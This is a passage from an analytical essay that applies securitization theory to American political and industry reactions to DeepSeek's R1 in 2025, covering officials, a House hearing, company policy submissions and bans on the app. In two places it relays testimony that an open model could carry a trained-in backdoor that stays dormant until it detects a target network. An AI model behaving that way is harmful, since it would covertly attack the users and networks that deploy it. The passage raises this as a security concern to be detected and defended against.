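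Trump spoke about DeepSeek at a dinner for House Republicans. The official transcript, *Remarks at a House Republican Conference Dinner in Miami, Florida* (2025), in the Daily Compilation of Presidential Documents, runs to twenty pages. DeepSeek takes up about half a page, between a boast about revoking Biden's AI order and a request for a defense bill. Trump said he had been reading about a Chinese company with a faster and much cheaper method of AI. He called this good "because you don't have to spend as much money", but added that nobody really knew whether the claim was true. He said the release "should be a wake-up call for our industries", which had to be "laser-focused on competing to win". American companies, he said, would now spend less and, he hoped, get the same result.

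Trump's remarks were hardly a securitizing move. He named no threat to the country and set companies a commercial task. He announced no new measure in response, since he had revoked Biden's order a week earlier. He used "positive" four times about DeepSeek and "wake-up call" once.

Trump spoke very differently about other subjects in the speech. He described an "invasion" at the southern border, in response to which he had declared a national emergency, sent troops and used military aircraft for deportations. He also said that China had essentially taken over the Panama Canal and that "we're not going to let that happen". In both passages he named an enemy and a danger, and in the one on the border he also described exceptional measures. He could easily have talked about DeepSeek in the same way.

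He did promise tariffs of up to 100% on foreign computer chips, but that was earlier in the speech, and he defended them as a way to bring factories back from Taiwan. In an interview for *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek* (Meyer, 2025), Robert Trager of Oxford University saw a "clear tension" between such tariffs and the drive to build American data centers, because they would make the chips much more expensive. A president who believed that national survival depended on AI would probably not have proposed a tariff that could double the price of the chips it requires.

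A president's listeners may hear a threat that he did not state, and "wake-up call" was repeated more widely than "positive". On 28 January, Trump's press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, repeated "wake-up call" and said that the National Security Council was studying the implications of DeepSeek's app. Such a review comes close to an exceptional measure in Floyd's sense. But according to The Express Tribune's *White House evaluates security risk* (2025), Leavitt gave no sign that any action would follow, and Axios' *White House "looking into" national security implications of DeepSeek's AI* (2025) noted that the implications were unclear.

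A reporter asked Trump whether DeepSeek was a national security threat. "No," he said, and he called it "a very good development". TMTPost's *DeepSeek Will Not Pose a National Security Threat* (2025) dates the exchange to 7 February. The Internet Governance Project (2025), a research group critical of technology controls, read this and other early steps as a possible shift towards treating AI as economic competition, and contrasted Trump with a Congress in which both parties put national security first. Trump's answer is good evidence that the official best placed to declare DeepSeek a threat had declined to do so, though a single answer to a reporter is weak evidence about later policy.

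### Other officials' first reactions

Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, came much closer to a securitizing move. On the Monday, as the law firm Mintz (2025) reports, he accused China of stealing American intellectual property and trying to "get a leg up on us on AI", and called this "a serious threat to us and to our economy and our security". He was complaining about Chinese trade practices in general, with DeepSeek as the latest example, but he named an enemy and a threat. As Speaker, he also had far more control over what the House voted on than Schumer had over votes in the Senate. Johnson stood on the stage with Trump in Doral that evening. The headline of Axios' *Johnson bashes China on AI, Trump calls DeepSeek development "positive"* (2025) contrasts their responses.

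David Sacks, the venture capitalist who advised Trump on AI, was not elected, but he spoke for the White House. In a post that Quartz quotes, he wrote that R1 showed "that President Trump was right to rescind the Biden EO" (the 2023 executive order) because the order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". R1 came out too late to have caused the decision, since Trump revoked the order that same day. Meyer also points out that China had recently adopted extensive safety rules for its own AI companies. Someone using Floyd's test, which relies on stated reasons, could easily credit DeepSeek with a decision that Trump had already made.

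Senator Mike Rounds of South Dakota, one of the Republicans in Schumer's working group, was calmer. He told reporters that the United States was "on the right track", according to Bloomberg Government's *China’s DeepSeek AI Model Triggers Urgency, Skepticism on Hill* (2025). He said China was "very aggressive", so America had to stay ahead and create incentives to build at home. Rounds was the Republican most likely to take up Schumer's appeal, but while he agreed that China was a rival, he did not agree that anything had gone wrong.

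Other members of Congress drew different lessons. John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, thought an open model might be "good news" because American companies could build on it, though he also passed on a suggestion that China might be lying. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, doubted that DeepSeek was as powerful as it seemed but wanted to keep America's best models out of Chinese hands. Ted Cruz, another Texas Republican, blamed Biden. The Republican and Democratic leaders of the House committee on China asked the White House to consider tighter export controls on chips (House Select Committee on the CCP, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Call For Tightening Export Controls on Chips*, 2025).

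The headline of NOTUS's *China’s DeepSeek AI Is Freaking Out Lawmakers* ends "but No One Can Agree On a Response". This split is close to Roe's distinction between identification and mobilization. Many members of Congress accepted that Chinese AI was a security problem, and hardly any needed Schumer to persuade them, but they did not agree on ordinary means of responding to it, let alone extraordinary ones.

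### The House hearing of April 2025

On 8 April 2025 a subcommittee of the House science committee held a hearing called "DeepSeek: A Deep Dive". *Transcript* (Hendrix and Lennett, 2025) is a lightly edited record of it. Members of both parties treated DeepSeek as an arm of the Chinese state. Brian Babin, the committee's Republican chairman, said that supporting the company was part of the Chinese Communist Party's plan to dominate technology. Haley Stevens, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, told visiting teenagers that the Communist Party had developed DeepSeek, but the company was an offshoot of a hedge fund.

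Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a science policy think tank, gave the subcommittee the most careful answer about the analogy. Under the heading "Was DeepSeek a 'Sputnik moment'?" in *Written Testimony of Tim Fist*, Fist (2025) calls the comparison "rhetorically powerful, but technically misleading". He gives three reasons. Sputnik was a dramatic leap, while DeepSeek's best work was about eight months behind the American frontier. The Soviets kept their rockets to themselves, while anyone can use DeepSeek's models. And DeepSeek relied on American chips and research, as Atalan also pointed out.

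The second and third reasons are convincing, but the first is weaker. Fist bases his eight-month figure on a comparison of V3 with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it was R1 that caused the alarm. OpenAI had released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, only about four months before R1. Fist also contrasts DeepSeek with a Soviet Union that "blew right past us", but later in the hearing he agreed with Darrell Issa, a California Republican, that Sputnik had not put the Soviets a step ahead and had only shown how close behind they were.

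Fist may also understate how unusual V3's low training cost was. He estimates that V3 cost about a tenth as much to train as equivalent American models from eight months earlier, and argues that this was "not too far off" the normal trend, since the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls about fourfold each year. At that rate, training would become about 2.5 times cheaper (4^(8/12)) in eight months, and a tenfold saving would take about twenty months. The tenfold figure depends on an outside estimate of the computing used to train Claude, so it may be too high, but if it is right, V3 was about a year ahead of the trend.

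Fist still warned that someone could train a hidden backdoor into an open model, so that software agents built on it would behave normally until they detected, for example, an American network. He wanted federal research on detecting such backdoors, prizes for American open models, and a team of government experts to assess Chinese models before they made headlines. DeepSeek had surprised Washington even though its papers were public. Much of this is risk grammar, concerned with vulnerabilities and monitoring, although Fist also wrote of outmaneuvering China in a race for superiority.

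Gregory Allen of CSIS cared less about whether the Sputnik label fitted. He said China had progressed steadily for most of a decade, and DeepSeek had caught up with the Americans during a plateau, just before the next advance. He expected chip controls to make that advance harder for China. He valued the American response to Sputnik, above all the National Defense Education Act of 1958, which he described as a plan to triple the number of engineers. He was most impressed that DeepSeek's technical staff had trained in China and had not worked for American companies. On that view, the real challenge from R1 was to American education, and export rules could not address it.

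Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, accepted the analogy without reservation. Ten months earlier he had told another committee that America was lucky not to have faced a Sputnik moment in AI, and now he said his "worst fears" had come true. He also cited Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, who had called China's rise in advanced computing "an existential threat to our country and the world". Guthrie was using the full language of securitization, and his chairmanship gave him real power over legislation. Yet Thierer mostly recommended that government do less. He wanted lighter regulation, support for open models, more energy and skilled immigrants, and a federal law to override state AI rules or put a moratorium on them. He dismissed industrial policy as costly gimmicks.

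Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, also said that the country was in a Sputnik moment, though she admitted that the phrase had become a cliché. She asked for public money for research, shared computing for universities, more openness about training data and a strong data protection law, which was nearly the opposite of Thierer's program. She was the only witness to reject the rivalry itself, saying that a cold war over AI was in nobody's interest. When Issa complained that China took everyone's data without paying, she replied that American companies did the same.

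So a witness's view of the analogy was a poor guide to what they wanted. Thierer and Stoyanovich both accepted it and disagreed about nearly everything else, while Fist thought it misleading and asked for a larger federal effort than Thierer did. All four could probably have given much the same advice without R1. The phrase helped them get a chance to testify and attention for their views, but it didn't help the subcommittee choose among them.

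### What Congress did with the appeal

Some observers had expected funding to follow quickly. Meyer quotes Ed Mills, an analyst at the financial firm Raymond James, who thought DeepSeek would most likely lead to more federal investment in AI research and infrastructure. The Oxford political scientist Ben Ansell predicted that if technology billionaires had as much influence as they imagined, they would convince Trump that the contest was "existential" and investment would keep growing.

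The CREATE AI Act, which would give researchers a permanent shared supply of computing power and data, was probably the closest bill to the law Schumer had asked for. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who chaired the April hearing, was one of its sponsors. But it too predated R1 and had failed in the previous Congress. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, recalled that several other bipartisan AI bills from the committee had never reached a vote on the House floor. In a February 2026 article for *The Washington Times*, Babin (2026) still described legislation on computing access and research as something his committee was "advancing".

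Congress did provide some money. The Republican tax and spending law of July 2025 included $150 million for the Energy Department to develop AI models for science, as well as funds for military AI. It passed without any Democratic votes, so it was not the bipartisan effort Schumer had wanted. Congress also funds AI through its regular defense and science budgets, but it is hard to tell how much of that money, if any, it added because of DeepSeek. Members also introduced bills against DeepSeek, but those aimed to keep a Chinese product out rather than to develop American AI.

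After Sputnik, Congress created NASA and passed the National Defense Education Act within eleven months. Almost fourteen months after Schumer's speech, Johnson and four other Republican leaders responded to a White House framework for AI law. In their statement, *House Will Work to Implement National AI Framework* (House Judiciary Committee, 2026), they declared that "Congress must take action" to beat China. They were still making Schumer's appeal, even though Republicans had controlled both chambers throughout that period.

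Democrats at the April hearing argued that policy was moving in the opposite direction from 1958. Lofgren said the administration had fired thousands of government technology staff and canceled research grants, and Stoyanovich said her laboratory was losing doctoral candidates to Europe. Allen shared some of this worry, pointing out that many researchers at OpenAI and Google had gone through graduate school on federal grants. Republicans could answer that the money was coming from private investors instead. Babin cited a Stanford estimate that private investment in American AI had reached $109 billion in 2024, compared with $9.3 billion in China.

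That answer marks a difference from the space race. In 1957 no company was going to pay for a moon rocket, so anyone who wanted one had to persuade Congress. By 2025 the largest technology companies were already spending vast sums on data centers, so a member of Congress could accept everything Schumer said about China and still see no need for a federal program. The opposition was also in a stronger position in 1957. Democrats held the Senate, and their leader, Lyndon Johnson, could call hearings and move bills while a Republican president played down the alarm. Schumer faced a similarly unworried president but lacked a Senate majority.

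## Laboratory leaders: Amodei's essay and OpenAI's submission to the White House

Schumer asked Congress for laws and money without saying which laws or how much. The heads of American AI companies made more specific requests. On 29 January 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay arguing that DeepSeek's success strengthened the case for limits on chip sales to China. On 13 March OpenAI sent the White House its proposals for the AI action plan that Trump had ordered in January, and cited DeepSeek in support of several of them. Both companies compete with DeepSeek. Neither could order the government to act, so in Floyd's terms they were making securitizing requests. They argued at more length than the politicians did, and readers can check their arguments step by step.

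### Amodei on the cost of V3

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei first disputes the popular belief that DeepSeek did for $6 million what cost American companies billions. He writes that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. He also thinks the real innovation was V3, the base model, because of its efficient engineering, rather than R1, the model people were excited about. Reinforcement learning for reasoning was so new, he argues, that spending $1 million on it instead of $100,000 brought huge gains, so for a while any company with a strong base model could match OpenAI's o1, as DeepSeek did with R1.

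Amodei argues that even V3 cost about what one should have expected. He estimates that the cost of training a model to a given standard falls about fourfold a year. A model finished around the time of his essay should therefore cost a quarter to a third as much as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had trained nine to twelve months earlier. V3 was also a weaker model, and he allows a factor of two for that. Combining the factors of four and two, he concludes that it would be "totally normal" for V3 to cost an eighth as much as American models from a year before.

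The expected saving is a factor of 2 × 4^*t*, where *t* is the gap in years, so a gap of one year gives eight. But DeepSeek trained V3 in November and December, and Amodei puts it seven to ten months behind the American models. His own dates therefore give a factor of about 4.5 to 6.3, which makes his figure of eight somewhat high. Whether V3 beat the trend depends on what Sonnet cost, which he does not disclose. If Sonnet cost $30 million, V3's $5.6 million was a saving of 5.4 times, in line with the trend, but if it cost $60 million, the saving was nearly eleven times, well ahead of the trend.

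The factor of two also explains much of the difference between Amodei and Tim Fist, whose figure of a tenfold saving over eight months put V3 about a year ahead of the trend. If V3 was half as good in Amodei's sense, the like-for-like saving was only fivefold. At the trend rate of fourfold a year, a fivefold saving takes about fourteen months, so V3 would still have been ahead, but by about six months rather than a year.

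All of this depends on numbers that outsiders cannot check. Amodei calls the fourfold rate a guess. His team's published estimate, from 2020, was 1.68-fold a year for better algorithms alone. At that rate, even after doubling to account for V3's weaker performance, the expected saving over a year would be only 3.4 times. He thinks the doubling is generous to V3, but he is comparing it with his own company's product. He checks his estimate by pointing out that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost customers about ten times less to use than GPT-4 had fifteen months earlier, a steeper fall than fourfold a year. Those prices include profit margins and running costs, though, so they are only a loose guide to training costs. His case against the "$6 million versus billions" story is very strong, but his further claim that V3 was "on-trend at best and probably not even that" is only plausible.

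Amodei accepts that a model can be on trend for the industry and still be a surprise coming from China, and he calls it "geopolitically significant" that a Chinese company was the first to show the expected savings. His co-founder Clark (2025) later wrote in *Questions for the Record*, his answers to the House committee on China, that by Anthropic's assessment R1 "temporarily narrowed" the American lead from 18 months to 6. Gaining a year with one release is unusual, whatever the trend in costs. The word "temporarily" is harder to reconcile with Clark's report that DeepSeek's updated R1 of May 2025 was still about six months behind in most of the areas Anthropic tested. He adds that DeepSeek had not released another major model by September, which he thought was probably because of a chip shortage.

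### From cheap models to export controls

Amodei argues that DeepSeek's models were ordinary progress, then concludes that they make export controls "even more existentially important than they were a week ago". He reaches this conclusion in five steps.

1. When training becomes cheaper, companies spend the savings on better models, so they go on needing more chips.
2. AI that is smarter than almost all humans at almost everything will take millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars, and will most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027.
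3. Several American companies will have the chips. China will have them only if it can get American ones, because its own are not good enough.
4. If China gets them, the world will be "bipolar", with powerful AI on both sides, and China could pull ahead by putting more of its talent and money into military uses. If it does not, the world will be "unipolar", at least for a time. Only the United States and its allies will have such AI, and they may be able to turn a temporary lead into a lasting one by using AI to build better AI.
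5. Only well-enforced export controls can keep millions of chips out of China.

These steps support the conclusion fairly well, but not the words "than they were a week ago". If DeepSeek's models were on a curve that everyone had "always factored in", as Amodei more or less says, they can't have changed the importance of chips very much. The best defense of the phrase is that chips matter more once China has engineers who can use them well. But Amodei already knew about those engineers, and what had changed in a week was how many people would read an essay about export controls. In a February interview with Schneider, host of the ChinaTalk podcast, he said that Anthropic had regarded DeepSeek as probably the most capable Chinese developer for over a year, and that people were "way overreacting" to R1.

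The cost trend Amodei describes also limits how long the controls could work. Suppose a certain kind of AI needs a million chips in 2027, and the number needed falls fourfold each year. A company with 50,000 chips, the number the research firm SemiAnalysis attributed to DeepSeek, would need a twentyfold reduction, which would take just over two years. This estimate is rough, partly because some of the fourfold trend comes from newer chips that China would not be able to buy. But it agrees with Amodei's remark to Schneider that a gap of more than two years "isn't feasible". A lasting American advantage would therefore require AI to greatly speed up its own development within about two years. In the essay, Amodei treats this as possible but does not estimate how likely it is.

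The fourth step drew the sharpest criticism. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China’s Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'* points out that American companies also put AI to military use, and that OpenAI had already partnered with the weapons maker Anduril. Anthropic is no exception, since Clark told Congress that all eighteen US intelligence agencies were using its models. So the case for a unipolar world has to be that democracies would use the power better, and Amodei supports that claim only by citing Beijing's human rights record and aggressive behavior abroad. Many readers will find that sufficient, but they may be less sure that any one group of countries should hold such power unopposed.

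404 Media also calls the choice between American and Chinese dominance a false one, because governments could restrain their own companies. In the interview with Schneider, Amodei answers that no authority stands above the United States and China the way the law does above American companies. He thinks agreements with Beijing might make things "10% safer" and are worth having, but that neither country would give up the technology without much stronger evidence of danger than anyone had. His argument is serious, but a public campaign to keep China from having powerful AI at all presumably makes even these agreements harder to reach.

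Amodei's best argument that controls can work is that smugglers can hide a billion dollars' worth of chips, but not a hundred billion. His argument from DeepSeek's stock of chips is weaker. According to SemiAnalysis, the company had a mixture of H100s, which the United States had never allowed Nvidia to sell to China; H800s, which were legal until October 2023; and H20s, a later design for the Chinese market that was still legal. DeepSeek had not confirmed any of this, and Nvidia said that DeepSeek's work complied with the rules. Amodei takes the mixture as proof that the controls were working, because otherwise DeepSeek would have had only H100s. But if it had, he could have called for better enforcement, so it is hard to think of a stock of chips that would have counted against the policy.

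The essay comes closer to a full securitizing move than anything Schumer or Trump said. Amodei names an adversary, a danger, a deadline and a measure, which is to keep the existing controls and add the H20 to them. He attributes the danger to the government that DeepSeek answers to, and not to the company. "I don't see DeepSeek themselves as adversaries," he writes, and he describes its staff as "smart, curious researchers".

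Amodei had made this argument before, as he acknowledges in the essay's first sentence. On 6 January, two weeks before R1 came out, Amodei and Pottinger (2025) called for strong export controls in *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage*, published in *The Wall Street Journal*. Matt Pottinger was deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term. In a passage quoted in CSIS's *AI Diffusion Framework*, they wrote that the first nations to build powerful AI would "gain a strategic advantage" over its development. DeepSeek gave Amodei a reason to repeat the argument and a receptive audience. In March, Axios (2025) reported that he and Clark were about to present it in person to Trump administration officials and congressional Republicans. In December 2025, another Anthropic witness, Chhabra (2025), still made access to advanced chips the main point of testimony to the Senate.

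One part of Amodei's reasoning is missing from the essay. When Schneider asked how someone who had warned about AI races could favor export controls, Amodei said the controls would allow time for safety. If America were two years ahead, it might use six months of that lead to make sure its own systems were safe. If the two countries were level, neither could risk slowing down. He said opponents of American safety laws were "absolutely correct" that China would jump ahead if America slowed itself down, and he saw a larger lead as the way to avoid this.

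Amodei is trying to use concern about a national threat to reduce a danger to humanity as a whole, and so to avoid the conflict between the two that Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells describe. But an export rule creates time for safety work without making anyone use it that way. An American company with a two-year lead over China may be only a few weeks ahead of the next American company. Amodei is right that a law could bind all the American companies at once, but Congress would have to pass it, and the race with China was already the standard argument against doing so. He admitted that his plan "may be futile".

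### OpenAI, from welcome to warning

OpenAI's first response to R1 was friendly. On the evening of 27 January its chief executive, Sam Altman, called R1 "an impressive model" and said it was "legit invigorating to have a new competitor", according to The Hill's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman calls DeepSeek model ‘impressive’*. He promised better models and said OpenAI would bring some releases forward. Axios' *Altman calls DeepSeek's R1 "impressive" and promises better models* (2025) quotes him as writing in the same posts that computing power was "more important now than ever before". One would expect a partner in Stargate to say this on a day when investors were doubting the need for it.

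Four days later, answering questions on Reddit, Altman said he thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" in keeping its technology closed. He said that not everyone at the company agreed and that changing this was not its highest priority. He expected OpenAI to stay in front but with "less of a lead" than before, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025). Altman did not treat DeepSeek as a danger to the country in any of these remarks.

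Lehane (2025), who signed OpenAI's submission of 13 March as the company's vice president of global affairs, presents the contest as one between "democratic AI" and the "autocratic, authoritarian AI" of a Communist Party determined to lead the world by 2030. He writes that R1 matters as a gauge of the competition and "not because of its capabilities", which at best equal those of several American models. Lehane describes DeepSeek as "simultaneously state-subsidized, state-controlled, and freely available", and says the Party could compel it to manipulate its models to cause harm.

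Lehane offers hardly any evidence for "state-controlled". The submission identifies no state shareholder, subsidy or official with authority over the company. It cites Chinese laws that oblige DeepSeek to hand over user data on demand, and asserts without a source that DeepSeek uses such data to train better systems for the Party. This passage links to only one outside source, a Cisco blog post on security tests of DeepSeek and similar models, which is about how the models behave, not who controls them.

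The available evidence about DeepSeek's ownership points away from state control. DeepSeek belongs to the hedge fund High-Flyer, and Futurism found no indication that the Communist Party owned or controlled it, although the Chinese government had come to guard it closely as a matter of national security. The Internet Governance Project calls OpenAI's statements about subsidy and control false. That may go slightly too far, since outsiders can't rule out local tax breaks or informal direction, but OpenAI had the burden of proof.

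It is much easier to defend the weaker claim that Beijing can put pressure on any company in China, and DeepSeek says in its privacy policy that it stores users' data there. This is a good reason for an American official not to type secrets into the app. It is a poorer reason to avoid the downloadable model, which an American company can run on its own computers without sending anything to China. The Internet Governance Project accuses OpenAI of blurring the distinction between the app and the model. It does not discuss the possibility, which Fist raised at the April hearing, that the model itself contains a hidden backdoor. It argues that no major breach attributed to China has ever relied on Chinese-owned apps or equipment, but that record is little evidence about the risks of software agents built on a Chinese model.

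The claim that DeepSeek "shows that our lead is not wide and is narrowing" is better supported. A single release can't show whether a lead is narrowing, but Clark's estimate that it had fallen from 18 months to 6 later gave the claim some support. Lehane also writes, however, that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year. At that rate, somebody was bound to offer a cheap reasoning model before long, and Americans would have been foolish to assume it would be an American company.

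### What OpenAI wanted

Lehane uses the narrowing lead to justify several requests, including relief from state laws. State legislators had introduced 781 AI bills that year, and OpenAI argues that such laws favor China because states can enforce them more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. It proposed protecting companies from state rules on the most advanced models if they volunteered to work with the Commerce Department on testing and security. Its example of such a rule is California's SB 1047, which the governor had vetoed six months earlier. Bills that have not become law cannot have slowed anyone down, so R1 is no better evidence for preemption here than it was in Andreessen Horowitz's version of the argument. The point about enforcement has some merit, but it applies to every American law, including the ones OpenAI wanted to keep.

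The submission's language is most extreme on copyright. OpenAI wanted the government to protect AI companies' right to train on copyrighted work under fair use, which allows some copying without permission. Lehane calls this "a matter of national security" and says that if Chinese developers can use all the data they like and American companies cannot, "the race for AI is effectively over". This is a claim about survival, or at least final defeat, in support of a rule that would also save OpenAI a great deal of money. Authors and newspapers were suing the company at the time.

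The argument assumes that American companies would have to do without the data if they lost fair use. They could instead pay for it, and the News/Media Alliance, a publishers' group, proposed licensing agreements to the same White House office, according to Just Security. Paying would put them at some disadvantage against rivals who did not, but this would fall far short of ending the race. DeepSeek's success also does not illustrate the danger well, because neither V3's efficient engineering nor R1's training in reasoning depended on having more copyrighted text than OpenAI had.

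For infrastructure, OpenAI asked for tax credits, federal loans, faster permits and a power line program as ambitious as the interstate highway program. Most of this is ordinary economic policy, but two proposals come closer to exceptional measures in Floyd's sense. OpenAI suggested a "national security waiver" from environmental review for data center power projects, and using the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to give data centers priority for transformers and gas turbines.

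The request about Chinese models is less sweeping than some critics thought. Lehane wanted to keep the three groups of countries in Biden's diffusion rule, put more countries in the top group and remove the caps on how many chips each could buy. In return, data centers in those countries might have to accept conditions, such as a ban on Chinese equipment and on models "that violate user privacy and create security risks". The Internet Governance Project read this as a call to ban Chinese models throughout the top group. On a narrower reading, it covers only certain models in certain data centers. But since OpenAI had just said that DeepSeek's users give up their privacy and security, the narrower reading would probably not have helped DeepSeek much. The critics are right that the request is hard to reconcile with a document that defines democratic AI partly as "free and fair competition".

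R1 does not seem to have prompted these proposals. In a statement published with the submission, OpenAI (2025) said that they derived from the Economic Blueprint it had released in January, a week before R1, except for the proposals on copyright, which were "updates". If DeepSeek influenced any of the proposals, it was most likely those on copyright. The submission does describe fair use as "even more critical" after recent events in China, but the lawsuits explain the updates at least as well.

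### Wang's "AI war"

The most warlike language of the period came before the alarm over DeepSeek. On 21 January, the day after R1's release, Alexandr Wang, the founder of Scale AI, took out a full-page advertisement in *The Washington Post* to tell Trump that "America must win the AI war". Wang told Albergotti (2025), in *Scale AI CEO to Trump*, that he did so because the new White House planned to support technology and was inviting advice from industry. In the accompanying letter, Scale AI warns of an "arms race" and of powerful Chinese advances "in the past month alone". That could well refer to V3, but the letter does not mention DeepSeek.

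Wang's company prepares data that others use to train their models, and his main advice was about data. He wrote that leading technology companies spent about 60% of their AI investment on computing, 30% on data and 10% on algorithms, while the government spent roughly 90% on algorithms. He wanted the government to spend more on AI overall and to divide the money more as the companies did. He also wanted every federal agency to have its data ready for AI by 2027.

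By April, Wang could cite DeepSeek in his appeals to the government, and in *Statement by Alexandr Wang* (Wang, 2025) he told the House Energy and Commerce Committee that it had "sent shockwaves around the world". He quoted Trump's "wake up call" as a comment on the spread of Chinese AI in general. He said that China led on data, America led on computing and the two were level on algorithms. He concluded that the country which "wins on data will almost certainly win the AI race", and asked for a National AI Data Reserve to hold the government's data in one place. He also asked for a single federal standard for AI, which he had not done in his January letter.

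R1 was an awkward example for Wang, because R1-Zero succeeded without human examples, which suggests that in some fields good data may matter less than people had thought. Wang was open about his interests, telling the committee that Scale supplied data to Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI and had won a Pentagon contract for AI in military planning. The members were pleased to see him, and one Republican said, "You're becoming a regular up here," according to The Japan Times.

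A foreign audience was harder to persuade. Axios' *Global AI fight* (2025) reports that at a technology conference in Doha in February, a journalist asked for a show of hands on whether America must win the AI war, and fewer than half a dozen people agreed. Wang, whose company had announced a deal with the government of Qatar that day, told the audience that AI should reflect the cultural differences between countries. A show of hands is weak evidence of opinion, but it illustrates Balzacq's point that the same claim can succeed or fail depending on who hears it. Wang evidently knew that he had to put his claim differently in Doha.

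### Anthropic and Google write to the White House

Anthropic answered the White House a week before OpenAI did. Anthropic (2025) uses R1 mainly to argue that the government should be able to test powerful models, foreign or domestic, quickly. The company says that R1 had no dangerous capabilities but answered most questions about biological weapons. This is risk grammar, since the worry is what some future model might let anyone do. The pages on chips use threat grammar, with adversaries and a lead to defend. They repeat Amodei's request to restrict the H20 and ask for more money for enforcement. They also ask the government to lower the limit, then 1,700 H100s (about $40 million worth), on orders that countries in the middle group of the diffusion rule could place without review. For American developers, Anthropic proposes 50 gigawatts of new power by 2027.

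The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic raise alarm over China's Deepseek* notes that neither company discussed the threat free models posed to its business of selling access to closed ones. Amodei did discuss it with Schneider, and said that a model's strength matters in the market, not whether people can download it. He may have been right about Anthropic's customers at the time, but as a seller of closed models, Anthropic also had reason to want this to be true.

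Google's submission, dated the same day as OpenAI's, does not mention DeepSeek. Google (2025) still asks for federal preemption of state laws on advanced models, for fair use in training, and for new power lines and faster permits. It refers to a "global AI competition" and says that America's lead "is not assured", but it leaves out the Communist Party's plans and the final defeat. Google disagrees with Anthropic on export controls and complains that the diffusion rule puts "disproportionate burdens" on American cloud companies, which include Google itself.

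The requests look like this side by side:

| Speaker | Lesson from DeepSeek | Main requests | Commercial interest | Earlier record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, January 2025 | China has engineers who can use the chips it gets | Stricter chip controls, including on the H20 | Competes with DeepSeek; sells no chips | Article of 6 January 2025 |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | Capable models can spread without safeguards | Government testing; chip controls; power | Already tests its models; wants government customers | Testing agreement with the government, August 2024 |
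| Lehane for OpenAI, March 2025 | The American lead is small and shrinking | Preemption; fair use; infrastructure; limits on Chinese models | Fewer state rules, free training data, weaker rivals | Economic Blueprint, January 2025, except on copyright |
| Wang, April 2025 | China is catching up and leads on data | National AI Data Reserve; one federal standard | Sells data services to AI companies and the Pentagon | Letter of 21 January 2025, except for the single standard |
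| Google, March 2025 | None | Preemption; fair use; power; lighter export rules | Develops models and sells cloud computing | No claim about DeepSeek to compare |

Each request fits the business interests of whoever made it, and most have an earlier version on record. Neither fact refutes the arguments, and people who run AI companies may well have held opinions about AI before DeepSeek. But if DeepSeek had persuaded these companies, their requests would probably have changed more after January. Google's submission also suggests that a company did not need DeepSeek to ask for preemption and fair use.

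The companies also made requests that the government could not grant together. Anthropic asked for tighter rules on chips, Google asked for lighter ones, and OpenAI wanted to abolish the national caps while keeping China out. Among think tanks, the Center for Data Innovation told the White House that export controls were hurting American companies "without meaningfully slowing China's progress", and cited DeepSeek's popularity among African developers as a reason not to restrict open models, Just Security reports. The Center for a New American Security suggested that the government release its own versions of Chinese open models with the censorship removed. An official who accepted that DeepSeek was a threat would still have had to choose among these proposals, and could have cited DeepSeek to defend almost any of them.

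## Bans on DeepSeek and the bill to cut AI ties with China

While AI companies were writing to the White House about chips and copyright, officials acted against DeepSeek itself. The mildest measures were emails telling government staff not to open the app. The most drastic was a Senate bill that would have outlawed nearly all AI trade and research with China.

### Government devices

On Friday 24 January 2025, before the alarm over DeepSeek, the Navy emailed personnel that they should not use the company's AI in any capacity. The fall in share prices evidently did not prompt this objection. The email falls just outside the baseline because the public learned of it only on the following Tuesday. NASA blocked DeepSeek a week later. The Commerce Department told its staff not to "download, view, access any applications, desktop apps or websites related to DeepSeek" on government equipment, according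 to Hedder's *US Commerce Department Bans China Based AI DeepSeek on Government Devices*.

Governors acted nearly as quickly. Texas banned the app from state devices at the end of January, and New York and Virginia followed in February, all by executive action, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025). Legislators in Georgia and Kansas proposed bills that also covered other Chinese models. Under the Governor of Virginia's *EO 46*, state employees had one day to delete the app, and nobody could use it on the state's wireless networks. Youngkin used stronger language than Schumer for a much milder measure, calling DeepSeek "a threat to the security and safety" of Virginians in *Governor Glenn Youngkin Bans DeepSeek AI on State Devices and State-Run Networks* (2025).

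These officials could act alone, so they were both the securitizing actors and the formal audience. They worried about where users' data went, which had little to do with the Sputnik comparison. A much less capable Chinese chatbot with the same privacy policy would have posed the same problem. The alarm mattered mainly because it made the app popular, which gave officials a reason to think their staff might be using it.

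### The app and the weights

DeepSeek's app sends each question to servers in China, along with account details and information about the device, but the downloadable model need not send anything there. An agency can download the model's weights (its parameters) and run them with ordinary open-source software, even on a machine with no internet connection. An American cloud company can also host the weights, in which case customers' questions go to that company.

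Running the weights locally removes the data security problem but not others. The model's training still shapes what it says about Taiwan. Software that comes with the weights could contain malicious code, although a careful buyer can inspect it. The hidden backdoor that Fist described to the House would be harder to deal with, because it would be in the weights themselves, where inspection is of little use. Banning the app is therefore easy to justify on grounds of data security, but banning the weights needs another reason, such as slanted answers, hidden flaws or a wish not to depend on a Chinese supplier.

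### The House committee's evidence

The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party made the fullest official case against DeepSeek in its report "DeepSeek Unmasked", published on 16 April 2025. The committee's Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, and its senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, released the report together. In the committee's announcement, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), they call the company a serious threat to national security.

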